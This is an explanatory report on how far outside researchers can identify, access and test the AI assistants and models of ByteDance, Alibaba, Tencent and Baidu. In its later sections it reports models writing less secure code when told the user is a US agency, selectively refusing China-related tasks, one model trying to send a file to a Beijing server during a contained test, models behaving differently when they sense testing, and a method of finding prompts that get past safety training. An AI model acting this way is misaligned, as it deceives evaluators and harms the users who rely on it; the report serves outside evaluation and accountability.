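# How Transparent Chinese Platform Companies' AI Systems Are to Outside Researchers

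## The companies, their AI services and what transparency means

An AI system is transparent to the extent that people outside the company that built it can find out how it works, what it can do and where it fails. In China, the most used AI assistants come mainly from platform companies, which are large internet firms that build AI models and offer them through their own apps and cloud businesses. The four main ones are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Their assistants reach hundreds of millions of people, but outsiders know fairly little about the systems that produce the answers.

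A model is the trained mathematical core of an AI system. A service is the product a person uses, such as the Doubao app, which combines a model with instructions, search, filters and other software. Companies often give both the same name, so the two are often confused.

### The four companies

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Its assistant, Doubao, has more users than any other in China. ByteDance names its model family Seed, after its research division, but also markets the models as "Doubao". Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells access to them. On 24 November ByteDance opened public testing of a second assistant app, Xiaodou, which focuses more on long-term memory and carrying out tasks, according to *字節跳動推出小豆搶奪個人AI入口*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網.

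Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce company, uses the name Qwen for both its models and its assistant. The models are much older than the app, which Alibaba launched in public beta in November 2025. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth; profit up on investment* reported that the company has since reorganised into four main units and given AI model applications a unit of their own.

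Tencent runs WeChat, the messaging app that people in China use for much of their daily life, and a large games business. Its assistant is Yuanbao and its model family is Hunyuan, whose newest member is Hy4. On 18 November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Yuanbao had not done as well as the company expected and that Tencent had cut its spending on it heavily, according to *腾讯大幅削减元宝投入* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Xiaowei, an assistant that Tencent is testing inside WeChat, already has 30 million daily users. Tencent also has WorkBuddy, an office agent (software that carries out tasks in several steps), with more than 10 million daily users by the company's count in The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). An assessment of Tencent's AI that covered only Yuanbao would now miss a large part of it.

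Baidu, the search company, calls both its models and its assistant Ernie. It introduced its latest model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, in November 2026.

The start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi assistant) and Z.ai compete with these firms. They are not platform companies, but they are sometimes a useful comparison.

### How many people use the assistants

IT之家's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026) reports the newest figure for Doubao, 419 million users in September 2026, from the Beijing analytics firm QuestMobile. The best source for comparing all four companies is QuestMobile's June ranking, reproduced in HK01's *內地AI原生APP用戶量排行｜DeepSeek未進前二 冠軍月活用戶近4億* (2026). Ernie is not in the top ten, so its own app must have had fewer monthly users than ninth-placed Kimi, which had 7.3 million. *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, lists QuestMobile's September figures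 for how often people open each app in a month.

| Company | Assistant | Model family | Monthly app users, June 2026 | Uses per user per month, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao | Seed | 382 million | 72.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen | 167 million | under 20 |
| Tencent | Yuanbao | Hunyuan | 49.8 million | 38.7 |
| Baidu | Ernie | Ernie | under 7.3 million | under 20 |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Xsignal, a rival firm, estimated that Doubao had 528 million monthly users in June, while QuestMobile counted 382 million for the same month. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App半年考*, an article in The Beijing News, explain that Xsignal's total covers the website as well as the app. QuestMobile's ranking covers only standalone mobile apps built around a model. It leaves out websites, desktop programs, browser plugins and the assistants that phone makers install at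 the factory, which together reach more people than any single app in the ranking. CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026) lists these exclusions and warns against adding up the apps' user counts, because many people use several assistants. The top three apps have 679 million users between them, but QuestMobile counts 499 million people for the whole category. CIW relied on press reports of the ranking because QuestMobile does not release the full report for free.

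Ranking standalone apps disadvantages Baidu and Tencent most because it misses people who use their assistants inside other apps. Many people use Ernie inside Baidu's search app, which had 604 million monthly users in September, according to the company's third-quarter results (Baidu, 2026). The operational highlights of those results include no separate count of Ernie users. The ranking also leaves out Xiaowei, which is inside WeChat.

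Companies and officials also measure use in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, and these claims are even harder to compare. Tencent calls WorkBuddy the most used AI product in China by this measure, at over 100 trillion tokens a day. Yet Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports more than 180 trillion for Doubao. Both claims can be true if the Doubao figure covers all use of ByteDance's models, including by cloud customers, while Tencent counts single products, but outsiders have no way to check this.

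### What happens to a question typed into Doubao

Suppose someone opens Doubao, picks its "Expert" mode and asks whether grapefruit juice is safe to drink while taking tablets for high blood pressure. The answer depends on the tablet, because grapefruit raises blood levels of some of these drugs, such as felodipine. Five layers of the service can shape Doubao's reply.

The lowest layer is the weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Software splits the text into tokens and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anything the model has learned about grapefruit and felodipine is stored in these numbers, but nobody can simply look it up there.

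To run a model, ByteDance loads its weights onto servers and chooses settings, such as how much randomness to allow and how much computation to use for reasoning before the answer begins. A model run this way is a hosted model. When ByteDance launched Doubao 2.0 in February 2026, it placed the strongest version, Doubao 2.0 Pro, behind the app's Expert mode and sold the series separately to developers through Volcano Engine, according to 鉅亨網's *字節跳動「豆包 2.0」上線！性能對標GPT-5.2、Gemini 3 Pro 但成本更低*, a report on a Taiwanese financial site. Developers use an API, a programming interface that lets their software send requests to the hosted models. An endpoint is a particular address and configuration at which a hosted model answers. Two endpoints with the same model name may still behave differently, because their settings can differ and because a company can replace the weights behind a name without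 announcing it.

The model receives the user's one-sentence question about grapefruit as part of one long text. Operators of assistants normally put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the question. These can set the assistant's name and tone, rule out topics or require a line about seeing a doctor. The service may also add web search results and earlier messages.

Guardrails are filters and monitors outside the model that check what goes in and what comes out. A filter can block a question before it reaches the model, or withhold the finished answer and show a stock reply instead. Downloaded weights do not include guardrails, so a person who runs a model at home gets none of the provider's filters.

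The last layer is the app itself, including its modes, its memory of the user and its connections to other software. This layer can contribute a lot to an answer. Reporters from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn asked Xiaodou whether a voucher they had bought on Douyin had become cheaper, without naming a shop or a product. The app searched their order history, found a 500-yuan voucher they had bought for 400, compared that with the current price and told them the price had not dropped, 世界新聞網 reported. Testing the weights alone would not reproduce that answer or reveal what might go wrong in producing it.

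Suppose Doubao declines the grapefruit question. Training may have made the model cautious about medicines, it may have been following an instruction to refuse, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The user sees the same screen in each case. A researcher who sends the question through the API avoids the app and probably its system prompt, though perhaps not every filter. The API's reply is decent evidence about the hosted model but weaker evidence about what Doubao's users get.

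### Four meanings of transparency

People may call an AI company open or secretive based on any of four things: whether others can download its models' weights, what it publishes, whether outsiders can test its systems, and what it tells regulators. A company can do well on one and badly on another.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run them. The press usually calls this "open source", but the training data and code may remain secret. Open weights help researchers greatly because they can query the model as much as they like, keep the version fixed and examine its internal calculations. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Plus as open source on the eve of the lunar new year in February 2026, according to *智能入口 進入雙王時代* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Over the same holiday, by Alibaba's count, more than 130 million people tried shopping with AI for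 the first time. The download contains neither the software that handled those purchases nor the instructions and filters around it. Alibaba therefore does well on transparency for this model's weights but poorly for the service that most people use. It also keeps some of its flagship models closed, so people can use them only through its own apps and interfaces.

A model card describes a model, its test results and its limits, and a system card also covers the safeguards around it. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the scores in these documents are self-reported, meaning that the developer published them for its own model. Baidu's quarterly results contain plenty of information, but little of it helps outside researchers study its AI models. Baidu reported that its robotaxis drove about 34 million kilometres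 in the quarter and that its revenue from renting out AI chips through the cloud nearly tripled. It described ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview as strong at coding and second "among open-source models" on one leaderboard, but did not give its rank among all models. Readers should not expect safety tests in an earnings release, but this one contains almost nothing about how the model behaves, even though Baidu presents the model as open.

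Researchers can test a model through an API without access to its weights, filters or logs, by sending inputs and reading the outputs. This is called black-box testing. ByteDance launched Doubao 2.0 Pro in its apps and through an API, but not as a download, so paying developers can question the model at length but cannot examine its internals. The public website Arena requires even less from a company. Its visitors compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max ranked ninth there for building web pages in the week to 22 November 2026, on 1,797 votes, but cautions that such votes record users' preferences rather than ability as such. Arena is one form of external evaluation, a test that people outside the developer design and run, with or without its cooperation. All testers face the problem of evaluation awareness,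 which means that a model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result.

Companies can disclose information to a regulator without making it public. Before Tencent could offer Yuanbao to everyone in China, it had to register the model behind it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and submit a safety assessment. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the assessments, so researchers in China or abroad cannot tell how forthcoming Tencent was with officials.

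### Why outsiders want to check

The most obvious reason for outside testing is that developers choose their own tests. When ByteDance launched Doubao 2.0, it said the model performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at roughly a tenth of the cost. That may well have been right, but ByteDance picked the comparison. Businesses want independent results before they commit to building on these models, and governments want them to judge how far Chinese AI has advanced.

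The safety argument rests on scale. If QuestMobile's figures of 419 million users and 72 uses per person a month cover the same group of people, those users open Doubao about a billion times a day. A dangerous answer that appeared in one use out of ten thousand would then appear around 100,000 times a day, and the company's own testers could easily miss it in a sample of a few thousand questions. Agents such as WorkBuddy and Xiaodou can do more harm because they also act on a person's files and accounts.

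Companies outside China keep the same kinds of secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also keep the weights of their flagship models closed and do not publish their full training data. Chinese companies are sometimes more open with weights. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.5-Plus, which it presented as a match for Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google offers only as a hosted service.

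## Finding out which model is running and how to reach it

Researchers cannot repeat a test of a Chinese AI service unless they know which model produced the answers. This is hard to find out because each of the four companies has several models and replaces them every few months, and the app usually shows only the name of the model family. The companies also decide how people can reach each model, and some types of access support much stronger conclusions than others.

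### Which models are open and which are closed

ByteDance keeps its best models closed. Doubao-Seed-2.0, from February 2026, came in Pro, Lite and Mini sizes, with a separate version for writing code. Doubao-Seed-2.1 followed on 23 June. 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reported that the new series was already running in Doubao products and in TRAE, ByteDance's coding tool, and that developers could reach it through Volcano Engine. DoNews' *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (2026) lists a Pro version for difficult tasks, a cheaper Turbo version for large volumes and an "Evolving" version that ByteDance updates every week.

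ByteDance's main open language model, Seed-OSS-36B, is much older. It has 36 billion parameters and was released in 2025. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of the Seed division, said in December 2026 that the team had done all of its pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) on Chinese chips, according to 聯合新聞網. Seed researchers also released Ouro, an experimental model that passes text through the same layers several times (邓 and 张, 2026, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*). Neither model is a downloadable version of Doubao.

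Alibaba has a more mixed record. Its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, has closed weights, as do Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that developers can use Qwen4-Max through an API and that Alibaba also offers it in three apps, Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder. The consumer Qwen assistant is not among them, so it may run a different model.

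The previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, has open weights. It has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token, according to 于 (2026), in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Alibaba has also released open weights for smaller models, including Qwen3.8-27B, and has promised small open models from the Qwen4 series. It gave no names, sizes or date when it made that promise, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

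Tencent presents its latest model, Hy4, as open. But when it launched the model on 4 November, it said the weights and technical safety documents would follow in the next few days, according to Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4* (2026). The preview version from August had 770 billion parameters, of which it used 49 billion at a time. Tencent developed that preview alongside WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, so researchers are most likely to find Hy4 in those products. It is less certain that the Yuanbao app runs Hy4, because in 2025 its users could switch from Tencent's own Hunyuan to DeepSeek's R1.

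Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 and ERNIE 5.1 closed. 聯合新聞網's *百度發布文心大模型5.0正式版 月活躍用戶已突破2億* reported that Baidu connected ERNIE 5.0, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, to the Ernie assistant in January 2026. The same article says that Baidu also makes derived and specialised models for its products, so an app labelled "ERNIE 5.0" might not run the full model. ERNIE 5.1, from May, has about a third as many parameters as ERNIE 5.0. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* notes that outsiders could not verify its reported performance without the weights, although they could repeat some tests through an API. The newest model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, has 280 billion parameters. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】百度發布最新基礎模型文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported that Baidu would release the model's weights on 25 November.

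| Company | Main closed models | Main open-weight models | Model reported in the consumer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao-Seed-2.0 and 2.1 | Seed-OSS-36B | Doubao: Seed 2.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen: unclear |
| Tencent | Earlier Hunyuan flagships | Hy4 (weights promised for November 2026) | Yuanbao: unclear; Hunyuan or DeepSeek in 2025 |
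| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview (weights due 25 November 2026) | Ernie: ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026 |

*Two Loops* (2026) is a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. Most of the models it describes as open are only open-weight, as are most of the models in this table.

### When Alibaba began to close its flagships

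Sources differ on when Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its flagship models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates the change to September 2025, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without weights. Stan describes the closed Qwen4-Max as a departure from earlier flagships, which suggests a later change.

Both dates are too late for the Max line. Alibaba launched it in January 2025 and from the beginning offered it only through its API and chat app, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) and 于 both describe Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model with public weights. If that is right, every earlier Max model was closed, including Qwen2.5-Max, which came before Qwen3-Max.

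Jordamøn has a point about emphasis. Alibaba was best known for its open models until 2025, and with Qwen3-Max it gave far more emphasis to a closed one. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* gives the model's size as more than a trillion parameters. Jordamøn also claims that Alibaba kept every later frontier model behind its API, but that does not fit the February 2026 release of Qwen3.5-Plus, which Alibaba presented as a match for Gemini 3 Pro. Alibaba then opened Qwen3.8-Max in August and closed Qwen4-Max in November. It seems to decide model by model, so whether one flagship is open does not reliably predict whether the next will be.

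### Why companies close their models, and whether openness will last

The usual explanation is money. Once a company has published a model's weights, any cloud provider can run the model and sell access to it, perhaps for less than the developer charges. ChinaTalk's spring 2026 newsletter article *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argues that Chinese developers cannot afford this for their best models, because chips are expensive and investors have been much less generous than in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into the start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), against roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba is far richer than a start-up, but it wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years and has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years, according to Jordamøn.

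These pressures do not explain everything, since Alibaba was under all of them when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. A possible reason, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, is that Moonshot and Z.ai had taken turns leading among open models while Alibaba held back its best ones.

ByteDance's position looks more settled. An August 2026 news summary on DoNews' *字节Seed* page describes ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, as committed to proprietary models developed entirely in-house. That fits Zhu's talk in December, in which he said ByteDance has not invested in other developers of general-purpose models because it wants to concentrate its resources on training larger models of its own.

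Security has become a third argument for withholding weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the weights or block anyone who misuses them. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links Qwen4-Max's stronger security measures to worries about open-weight models and hacking, but does not report that Alibaba withheld the weights for that reason. Inc. Russia reported in December that DeepSeek had written down conditions under which it might withhold its strongest models.

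The best argument that Chinese openness will last is that it has served both the companies and the state. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines still need cloud computing for their finished products, Jordamøn reports. Open weights also spread Chinese technology abroad. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March, which turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model uses Qwen. Xi Jinping has publicly encouraged open source. But China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models, so state support may come with limits.

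ChinaTalk doubts that the government will pay for openness. A reader replied that the shift away from open models would take years and end in a mixture of open and closed models, with China perhaps still releasing far more open models than the United States. The reader's forecast has been more accurate so far. ChinaTalk described the Tencent and Baidu flagships as closed, but by November both companies were promising weights for their newest models. Researchers can probably count on a steady supply of open Chinese models, but any particular company's best model may not be among them.

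### Testing through the app

Only the consumer app lets researchers test what the public uses, with the system prompt, web search, memory and guardrails in place. A foreign researcher may struggle to open an account because China's Cybersecurity Law requires many online services to tie accounts to real identities, which apps usually do through a mobile phone number.

The app gives a tester little control. The company can change the model overnight, and ordinary users cannot lock the version or reduce the randomness of its answers. Consumer terms often forbid automated use, which can leave a tester typing questions by hand. Someone who asks Doubao 200 medical questions this way can say how often the app gave dangerous advice that week, in that mode and on that account. As with the grapefruit question, the test would not show whether the model or a filter was responsible.

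### Testing through an official API

An API lets a tester send thousands of identical requests and control some of the settings. Baidu's counterpart to Volcano Engine is Qianfan, and Tencent's TokenHub offers its own models and other companies' models through one interface. Cost is seldom the obstacle. A test with 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each and answers averaging 1,000 tokens would cost 330 yuan, or less than $50, at the prices DoNews gives for Seed 2.1 Pro (6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens). Long reasoning before each answer would raise the cost.

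Identity checks are more likely to be a problem. Chinese cloud providers normally ask mainland customers for identification, either an identity document for a person or registration papers for a company. International endpoints can be easier to use. TecAdmin lists Qwen4-Max in Singapore and Virginia at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

Results from the Virginia endpoint may not apply to users in Beijing. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so Alibaba has a reason to filter the two endpoints differently. A tester with access to both can check for differences cheaply by sending each the same few hundred questions.

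Being able to request a fixed version matters just as much. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August and by 2 September had upgraded it with further training for coding and office-style tasks, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). It named the new version Qwen3.8-Max-0902. Dated names like this, which developers call snapshots, let other researchers request the same version later, as long as Alibaba keeps it available and doesn't change its weights. Qwen4-Max has the undated identifier "qwen4-max", which Alibaba could later point at different weights. ByteDance's Evolving model is the hardest to study because a two-week test would cover at least two versions.

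The provider's terms of service can also stop a test. Safety researchers send requests that resemble misuse, such as hundreds of attempts to obtain malware, and an automated monitor may suspend the account halfway through. The terms may restrict reverse engineering or what customers do with the model's output. Before starting, a tester should save a dated copy of the terms for the exact region and account type, ask the provider in writing about anything ambiguous, and check when the provider plans to retire the version under test.

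With those precautions, API results are good evidence about one hosted model at one endpoint, though weaker evidence about the app.

### Testing downloaded weights

Downloaded weights give a tester the most control. A cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) lets others confirm they have exactly the same files. The tester can also retrain the model or remove its safety training to see what the model could do without it. A licence takes the place of terms of service. Alibaba released many of its older Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that does not restrict testing.

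The main obstacle is hardware. Storing Qwen3.8-Max's 2.4 trillion parameters at one byte each takes 2.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would require at least 18 of them. Seed-OSS-36B needs only about 72 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one.

Researchers without such hardware can pay an independent company to run an open model for them, but they then have to trust that company's account of which files it loaded and which settings it chose. For a closed model, a third-party site can usually only pass requests on to the developer's own API.

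Results from testing a model's downloaded weights are strong evidence about that model, and anyone with enough chips can check them. They do not show how often the developer's service gives the same answers.

### Why an open relative is a poor substitute

Seed-OSS-36B, ByteDance's nearest open model to Doubao, is a very poor substitute for researchers who cannot study the closed flagship in depth. It dates from 2025, and ByteDance has since released at least two generations of Doubao models. A failure in Seed-OSS might suggest something to test in Doubao, but it cannot show that Doubao fails in the same way.

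Alibaba's models offer a closer comparison, though they still differ substantially. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters, but Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of them per token and Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion. TecAdmin reports that Alibaba also changed the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is closer to Qwen4-Max in design, but it has only 125 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a description of it as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture.

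Training matters even more for safety tests. According to Stan, Alibaba says it removed training data that would improve Qwen4-Max's skill at hacking attacks and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If those measures worked, tests of Qwen3.8-Max would overstate how readily Qwen4-Max helps with an attack. Qwen4-Max is also more capable, so the same tests could understate what it can do when it does help. Nobody can work out the net effect without testing Qwen4-Max itself.

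Related open models are more useful for developing methods. A team could use Qwen3.8-Max to find prompts that get past safety training, then try those prompts on Qwen4-Max through its API and base any finding about Qwen4-Max on that model's answers.

### Why a hosted model may differ from a local copy

Identical weights can give different results on different machines. The host may add a system prompt, web search or filters, and its settings may also differ, which is easier to overlook. Qwen4-Max reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off, and it accepts three levels of effort: low, high and extra high. According to TecAdmin, Alibaba's API treats a request for "medium", a level that other providers offer, as "high". A researcher who compared several companies' models at "medium" effort would therefore make Qwen4-Max reason more than intended.

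After each turn of a conversation, Qwen4-Max's API returns an encrypted block of reasoning that the user's program must send back unchanged. If a test program drops this block, the model loses part of its earlier reasoning and may look worse at long tasks than it is.

Many people who run models at home use quantised copies, which store each parameter with fewer bits. Quantisation lets a large model fit on a smaller machine but makes it somewhat less accurate. Willison tried a quantised copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a small desktop computer. That is a sensible way to get to know a model, but a wrong answer from such a copy might come from the quantisation rather than the original model.

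The length of the hidden system prompt could also affect results. According to a summary on DoNews, ByteDance's Seed team found that DeepSeek models' ability to retrieve facts from long texts rises and falls in a regular pattern, by up to 40 percentage points. The team traced this to how the models compress their working memory in blocks. A longer system prompt shifts every later word relative to those blocks, so it could presumably change the result even if its content were irrelevant to the question.

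When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on rented cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its set-up, it repeated GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had published. Agreement on one test does not rule out every difference, but a faulty set-up would often have lowered the score. Anyone testing Qwen3.8-Max or Hy4 locally could run the same check at modest cost.

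### Booz Allen's coding tests

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by the US government contractor Booz Allen, shows why these details matter. It tests whether Chinese models write less secure software for the US government than for other users. The firm compared Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Only Qwen3-Coder comes from a platform company, and it is a specialised coding model with open weights.

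The basic design was good. The model received a one-line system prompt and a task, such as building an administrator's console with user accounts and audit logs. The baseline prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and another version added that the code was for a US federal agency. The task stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the number of security flaws would have to come from the added words.

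Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt mentioned a federal agency. MiniMax's score rose by 20% and DeepSeek's by 5%, as Fox News also reported. Kimi's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 trials for vulnerabilities, although its main report cites more than 2,800 trials and its *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* gives a full total of 3,389. The tests used five models and 27 versions of the system prompt. If the scored trials were spread evenly, each combination would have seven or eight, shared among several coding tasks. The firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times, which helps, but it published no margins of error. The 5% rise for DeepSeek could easily be chance. The result for Qwen3-Coder is harder to dismiss,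 though it needs repeating.

Booz Allen lists "cloud API vs. locally hosted" among the factors it varied but does not report separate results for the two, so the study does not establish where the behaviour comes from. It nevertheless concludes that the largest risks probably lie in how the models are built, meaning their weights and the rules that guide their answers. If the 130% rise appeared in a local copy of Qwen3-Coder, the weights would be responsible, but if it appeared only through a cloud API, the host's software or hidden instructions would be a more likely cause.

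An example in the appendix shows why the means of access matters. MiniMax's API shows the reasoning its model writes before answering. When the model was asked for air-defence code, its reasoning quoted a rule against military assistance as part of its instructions, but it wrote the code anyway. Booz Allen's own system prompt was generic, and the firm attributes the rule to training. That may be right, but a host could also have inserted the rule as hidden text. Running the downloaded weights without a system prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

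The appendix also describes 20 prompts about sensitive work for US agencies, each with matched versions about China and Russia. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and completed the Russia version in every case. But in the chart of average refusal rates, no model refused much more than 80% of China-related tasks. The matched prompts are still useful, because a general reluctance to help the US government would affect both versions. Selective refusal therefore seems real, but less consistent than the appendix reports.

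Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban these models from its systems, and it sells testing services of the kind it says the government needs. Its data are still worth considering because they come with unusually full prompts, but its stake in the results is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. Any well-equipped laboratory could do so without Alibaba's permission, since Qwen3-Coder has open weights.

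### What outsiders can establish about Doubao

The clearest public evidence of which models Doubao runs on comes from a minor product launch. When ByteDance released a Doubao app for Huawei's HarmonyOS computers in October 2026, the app's description listed Doubao 2.1 Turbo and Doubao 2.1 Pro as its models, according to IT之家's *豆包登陆华为鸿蒙电脑端，首版本搭载 2.1 Turbo / Pro 模型*. This fits 杨's report from June that Seed 2.1 was running in Doubao products.

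The app also uses models for other tasks. IT之家's *一张图能改 100 遍、直出透明背景，字节跳动发布新一代图像创作模型 Seedream 5.5* reported that ByteDance began adding Seedream 5.5, which makes and edits images, to Doubao in November. ByteDance also has a separate model for live voice and video calls, SeedRealtime 1.0, which IT之家's *豆包实时音视频通话模型 1.0 API 全量上线，可实现边看边听边说全模态实时交互* describes as an API for developers. A user who types a question, asks for a picture and then makes a call may use three different models in one app.

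| Question about Doubao | What public evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which family writes the text answers? | Seed 2.1, since June 2026 | Whether every device and every user gets it |
| Which version answers a given question? | The HarmonyOS computer app launched with 2.1 Turbo and 2.1 Pro | Which of the two handles a particular request |
| What runs in Expert mode? | Doubao 2.0 Pro, at its launch in February 2026 | When, or whether, 2.1 Pro replaced it there |
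| What makes the images? | Seedream 5.5, which began to reach users in November 2026 | Whether a particular user has it yet |
| What handles voice and video calls? | ByteDance sells SeedRealtime 1.0 for this purpose | Whether the app uses the same model |
| Does the app match the API? | Both offer models called 2.1 Pro and 2.1 Turbo | Whether the weights, settings and filters are the same |
| Can outsiders inspect the weights? | No, because ByteDance offers these models only as a service | Almost everything about how they work inside |

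Researchers cannot confirm which model Doubao is running by asking it. An assistant may repeat its system prompt, or it may name another company because it was trained on text generated by a rival's model.

Comparing answers works better. A tester could choose 100 prompts with short but variable answers, such as "Name a random city," and send each one 20 times to the app, to 2.1 Pro and to 2.1 Turbo. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the app's mix of answers might resemble one model's much more than the other's. A close match would be good evidence that the app uses that model. Doubao's system prompt could change the answers from the same weights, so a poor match would be only weak evidence against it.

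Until ByteDance publishes model version numbers for its Doubao app, the safest way to label a test of the app is to list the device, app version, mode, account region and dates. The name "Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro" should be kept for results from the API endpoint of that name.

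## Reading what the companies publish

Once testers have identified which model is running, they can read what the company has published about it. The main documents are model cards, written for the model's users, and technical reports, which explain to other researchers how the developer built it. Companies use both names loosely, so researchers can judge a document better by a fixed checklist than by its title.

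The checklist used here has nine items. The first three are architecture and size, training data, and computing used, which describe what the company built. Capability tests measure what the model does well, and dangerous-capability tests measure whether it could help someone with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Safeguards, outside testers and known failures help a reader decide how much to trust the model. The last item, changes between versions, helps a reader check whether the document still describes the model on sale.

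### Nine items, four companies

ByteDance's main document is the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), and Baidu's is the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026). Tencent published a card for Hy3, the predecessor of Hy4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In its April announcement of the preview version, Tencent (2026) also gave the model's size. A search found no report or card for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, so its column relies on press reports from the launch.

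In the table, "not found" means the document lacks the item or, for Qwen4-Max, that the search found no document containing it. A dash does not indicate whether the item is present or missing.

| Item | ByteDance: Seed2.0 card | Alibaba: Qwen4-Max launch | Tencent: Hy3 card and announcements | Baidu: ERNIE 5.0 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Not found | 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion per token | Mixture of experts; 295 billion parameters, 21 billion per token | Mixture of experts; about a trillion parameters or more |
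| Training data | Not found | Removed data that would improve hacking skill; otherwise not found | – | Text, images, video and audio; details – |
| Computing used | Not found | Not found | – | – |
| Capability tests | More than 100 | – | At least eight | Yes, in several media |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Not found | Not found | – | – |
| Safeguards | Not found | Extra safety training on weapons-related risks | – | – |
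| Outside testers | Not found for safety | Not found | – | – |
| Known failures | Yes, in some detail | Not found | – | – |
| Changes between versions | Scores compared with Seed1.8 | New attention mechanism | Dated account of development | – |

Three of the four columns describe models the companies have since replaced. The safety documents Tencent promised for Hy4 could fill several of the gaps in Tencent's column.

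### What ByteDance discloses about Seed2.0

The Seed2.0 card covers the Pro model and the smaller Lite and Mini versions. ByteDance put Pro into the Doubao app at launch, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026).

Most of the card is test scores, which ByteDance prints beside those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models from Anthropic. For agent tests, ByteDance generously gives each rival whichever score is higher, the rival's published one or ByteDance's own measurement.

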